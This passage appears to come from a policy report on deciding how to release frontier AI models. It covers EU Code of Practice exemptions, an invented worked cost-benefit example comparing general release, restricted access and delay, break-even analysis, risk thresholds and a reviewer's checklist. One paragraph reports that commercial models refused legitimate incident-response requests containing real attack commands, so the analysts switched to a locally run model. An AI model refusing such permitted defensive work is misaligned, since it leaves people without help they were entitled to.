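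Both countries use these tests to decide whether a restriction would work, not whether a release would do any good.

### What the EU Code of Practice allows

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. One chapter covers the most capable models, which could pose large-scale risks. A developer that signs this chapter has to assess those risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It also has to adopt safety measures, such as misuse filters, to limit what people can do with the model, and security measures to keep people from stealing it.

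The code exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues read this as letting developers measure security risk relative to open models, but find it less clear whether developers may do the same for safety risks.

There is a good reason to treat protection against theft differently from filters. Thieves gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one, but filters still stop people who wouldn't find the free model or manage to run it.

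The security exemption has a weakness, because "less capable" is hard to apply to models that are good at different things. A closed model might score below an open one on nine tests out of ten but be far better at designing proteins. It would be weaker on average, but a thief interested in biology would still want it. The exemption is safe only if the developer compares the models on each dangerous ability.

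A developer may also do less safety testing if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it was built and how it behaves. There must also be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A developer therefore can't justify less testing by showing that its model is no worse than a rival's dangerous one.

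## A worked test with numbers and how to review one

This example and all its figures are invented. A company has finished a model that is very good at computer security and plans to offer it through its own online service. Safeguards that will remove the harm added by releasing the model will be ready in three months. The company can release the model to everyone now without safeguards, give it only to vetted defenders for three months, or withhold it from everyone until the safeguards are ready. All three plans lead to the same general release with safeguards after three months, so the test only has to compare what happens before then.

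### The cost of each option

General release would give users $4 billion of benefits a month, including the part they pay the company for. Other models would replace 70% of this, so a three-month delay costs $4 billion × 3 × 0.3 = $3.6 billion.

Without safeguards, general release carries a 0.5% chance per year of enabling attacks on banks and power grids that cost $10 trillion, somewhat less than the estimated cost of COVID-19. Over a quarter of a year, the gross expected harm is 0.005 × $10 trillion × 0.25 = $12.5 billion. Rivals' models would cause a share h of that harm even without the release, so the release adds $12.5 billion × (1 − h).

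Restricted access loses 80% of the unreplaced benefit, or $2.88 billion, and causes 2% of the harm that general release would.

The cost of an option is the benefit it loses plus the harm it adds, compared with giving everyone a perfectly safe model today. In billions of dollars:

- general release: 12.5 × (1 − h)
- restricted access: 2.88 + 0.02 × 12.5 × (1 − h)
- delay: 3.6

| Cost in $ billion | Rivals replace 80% of the harm | Rivals replace 20% of the harm |
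|---|---|---|
| General release | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Restricted access | 2.93 | 3.08 |
| Delay | 3.60 | 3.60 |

General release is best if rivals replace 80% of the harm, and restricted access is best if they replace 20%. The company's model is the same in both columns, so testing that model alone could not show which option is best.

The result also depends on the company being able to add safeguards later. If it published the weights, the model would stay in circulation without safeguards. Gross expected harm would reach $50 billion in the first year, and even if rivals' models would have caused 90% of that harm anyway, the remaining $5 billion would exceed the cost of a three-month delay.

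### Where the answer changes

General release and restricted access cost the same when:

12.5 × (1 − h) = 2.88 + 0.25 × (1 − h)

12.25 × (1 − h) = 2.88

h = 1 − 2.88/12.25 ≈ 76%

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives, so the company may have little evidence about whether the true share is above or below 76%.

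Wrongly choosing general release is much more expensive than wrongly choosing restricted access. If the company chooses general release and rivals turn out to replace only 20% of the harm, the choice costs $6.92 billion more than restricted access would have. If it chooses restricted access and rivals replace 80%, the choice costs only $0.43 billion more than general release would have. If those are the only two possibilities, the company should choose general release only if it is at least 94% sure that rivals will replace 80% of the harm.

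The replaced share is also an average over very different attackers. Suppose well-funded groups would cause 60% of the harm and could do 95% of that harm with other models. Amateurs would cause the remaining 40% and could do only 20% of their share without the new model. The overall replaced share is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%, so restricted access is better. A company that thought only about the well-funded groups would use 95% and choose general release.

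*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats these groups separately. In a simplified version of its model, there can be a break-even speed, and open release does more good than controlled access if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than that. But if amateurs would do enough damage with an open model, controlled access stays better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

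Other inputs can also change the answer. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the case in which rivals replace 80% of the harm and general release is best.

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which restricted access is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm that rivals replace | 80% | 76% |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.59% |
| Share of benefit that rivals replace | 70% | 74% |
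| Share of unreplaced benefit that restricted access keeps | 20% | 32% |

All four break-even values are close to the assumed values, and nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to within a fifth. Small errors can also combine to change which option costs less. If rivals replace 78% of the harm and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.55%, neither input has reached its break-even value, but general release costs $3.03 billion and restricted access costs $2.94 billion.

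The case for restricted access is much more robust when rivals replace 20% of the harm. General release would then be better only if the yearly chance of catastrophe were below 0.15%, less than a third of the assumed value. Restricted access would be slightly better even if rivals replaced none of the benefit.

A sensitivity analysis can mislead if the analyst chooses the input ranges badly. Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open weights, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each was best under some assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. That share fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. These percentages aren't probabilities, and a reviewer should ask why the analyst chose each range.

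### Checking the assumptions about restricted access

The example makes the demanding assumption that restricted access causes only 2% of the harm of general release. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) gave a central estimate of $67.9 billion a year for the harm from public access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. To keep the harm below $1 billion a year, restricted access would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. They don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this.

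The dollar figures are rough because they all scale with an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, and the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. With the same proportions, the harm from public access would be between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

A net-benefit test couldn't use the $67.9 billion figure directly, because the figure measures harm against a world without AI and leaves out what defenders gain. About 73% of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Subtracting the harm attackers could cause with rivals' models would lower it further.

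Restricted access can be better than delay even if it causes more than 2% of the harm of general release. If rivals replace 20% of the harm, restricted access remains better until that share reaches about 7%. If they replace 80%, the limit is about 29%.

The benefits of restricted access depend on how quickly the chosen defenders act. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the restricted period ends:

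chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the period in years. At Commey's illustrative rates, defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year, so a three-month period gives a 42% chance of success. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, even a year gives only an 11% chance. A company that promises defenders a head start should therefore measure how long they take to install fixes, as well as how many have access.

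### When release speeds up a rival

So far the example has ignored rivals' reactions. In the case where rivals replace 80% of the harm, suppose general release leads a competitor to launch its own unsafeguarded model a month early. This adds $1.5 billion of expected harm, after subtracting the benefits of having that model sooner.

General release now costs 2.5 + 1.5 = $4 billion. Restricted access still costs $2.93 billion and delay $3.6 billion, so general release has gone from the best option to the worst. Any extra harm above $0.43 billion would have made restricted access better than general release.

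This assumes the competitor doesn't react to restricted access. If news of the restricted programme led the competitor to launch just as early, restricted access would cost $4.43 billion and delay would be best. A company should therefore estimate rivals' reactions to each option separately.

### Adding a risk threshold

A risk threshold can override all of these calculations. The 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe from general release is 0.125%, or 1 in 800, over three months. If rivals would cause 80% of that harm anyway, release adds a 1 in 4,000 chance.

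Suppose a regulator bars any release with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe over the period. General release fails whether the regulator measures absolute or marginal risk, even before counting the rival's reaction, when it was the cheapest option. It would still fail if the model's benefits were a hundred times larger. Restricted access passes, because its absolute risk is 2% of 1 in 800, or 1 in 40,000. Obeying the threshold costs $0.43 billion, the difference between restricted access and general release.

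With a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000, the result depends on whether the limit applies to absolute or marginal risk. If it applies to absolute risk, restricted access fails, which leaves only delay, the most expensive of the three options. Restricted access passes if the limit applies to marginal risk, because rivals' models reduce the added chance to 1 in 200,000.

### A reviewer's checklist

The table lists six faults that a reviewer should look for and the direction in which each one usually pushes the answer.

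| Fault | Usual effect | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The company chose the baseline after seeing the results | Favours release | A dated record of the baseline from before testing |
| It discounted harms for availability but not benefits | Favours release | Both replaced shares, with evidence for each |
| It counted its own revenue as a public benefit | Favours release | The value to users, with payments counted only once |
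| It left out middle options | Favours general release or full delay over restricted access | The cost of at least one form of restricted access |
| It gave no break-even values | Hides how close the decision is, in either direction | The value of each main input that would change the answer |
| The decision-maker profits from release | Favours release | A review by someone with no financial interest |

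Changing the baseline from rivals' current models to the models they are likely to release soon could raise the replaced share of harm from 20% to 80%. In the example, that cuts the cost of general release from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. A company that can choose its baseline afterwards has many options. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that some developers even compare their models with human performance.

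A company can also change the standard a model has to meet. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that, under a literal reading of its threshold, many models already gave "significant help" to people developing novel chemical and biological weapons. It said that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording, as Anterola and colleagues report. By August, the threshold covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and Anthropic concluded that its models didn't meet it, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had given notice and a reason, but a reviewer should still ask for the result under both wordings.

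*Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. One company announced a new schedule for its risk reports without mentioning that it had dropped a rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. A reviewer should therefore compare each new version with the previous one, as well as read the announcement.

Companies should also decide in advance how many times they will run each test. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, so a company that can keep adding attempts can more easily get the answer it wants. Anterola and colleagues recommend fixing the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand.

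Dudley, Belzer and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis*, advise readers to check that an analysis presents benefits and costs symmetrically. If the company in the example subtracted the harm that rivals would replace but not the benefit, delay would seem to cost $12 billion instead of $3.6 billion, and the break-even share of harm replaced by rivals would fall from 76% to 22%. If it subtracted only the replaced benefit, general release would look worse than restricted access however much of the harm rivals replaced.

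A reviewer also needs evidence that users could really switch. Commey describes how Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models when it investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems. The models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on its own computers. For that task, the commercial models replaced none of an unrestricted model's benefit, regardless of their scores on security tests.

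The $4 billion monthly benefit already includes what users pay. If the company added $1 billion in monthly revenue to that figure, it would count those payments twice, and the break-even share of harm would fall to 57%. Revenue that the company takes from a rival is mostly a transfer, which OMB lists separately from benefits and costs.

**Middle options.** If the company compared only general release and delay, the break-even share would be 71%. At shares between 71% and 76%, it would choose general release even though restricted access would be better. Below 71%, it would delay the model for everyone, even though restricted access would cost about half a billion dollars less.

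*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this in computer security. In the paper's model, defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and exploit it, or work backwards from the fix. Giving both sides the same AI system therefore leaves attackers with fewer steps. Withholding it from both does no better than giving it to both, and giving defenders early access is better than either.

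Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers remain a generation behind while defenders have early access, and they took their estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models. Commey's model lets attackers find substitutes during that time. In its central case, early access for defenders still ranks first, but only narrowly ahead of publishing the weights immediately with safeguards. In practice, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public got the model, though other tools might have found some of them.

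A company could truthfully report that general release has a higher net benefit than restricted access if rivals would cause 80% of the harm anyway. Without break-even values, readers wouldn't know that an error of four percentage points would reverse the answer. Anthropic gave no such values in February when it concluded that its work passed a societal cost-benefit test, so readers can't tell how much worse the risks would have to be for the work to fail.

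**Profit.** Suppose the company would earn $900 million more from three months of general release than from restricted access, and expects to bear 1% of any harm it adds, through lawsuits and lost business. If rivals replace 20% of the harm, general release adds $9.8 billion more harm than restricted access, and the company bears $98 million of it. The company gains about $800 million from general release, while everyone together loses $6.92 billion. Restricted access would be more profitable only if the company bore more than 9% of the harm.

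According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Amodei has said that AI companies lack incentives to be honest about the technology's risks. But profit doesn't always favour release. Commey points out that a company may prefer to restrict access too much if doing so protects its subscription revenue and it ignores what defenders without access lose. The reviewer should therefore ask how much the company would earn from each option.

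### Scoring a test and reopening it

A reviewer could adapt the scoring method in *Assessment Methodology for Economic Analysis* (2018), published by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers an analysis's scope, methods, estimates of effects, transparency and documentation. The reviewer marks each element as fully met, partly met or not met, and explains any shortcomings in writing. The reviewer then judges whether the whole analysis informs decision-makers, does so with caveats, needs more work or fails to inform them.

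An analysis that considers only release and delay would lose marks for its methods, because GAO expects an analysis to cover all relevant alternatives, including no action. One without a sensitivity analysis would lose marks for transparency. Full marks would mean only that the analysis was properly designed, not that GAO agreed with its conclusion.

Commey adds that a release decision should state the period it covers, the groups it affects and each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the release. It should also list the events that would reopen it, such as a new foreign open-weight model, a large fall in running costs or the removal of a model's safeguards. Substitutes are arriving sooner. In 2025, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking. By July 2026, its estimate had fallen to four to seven months.
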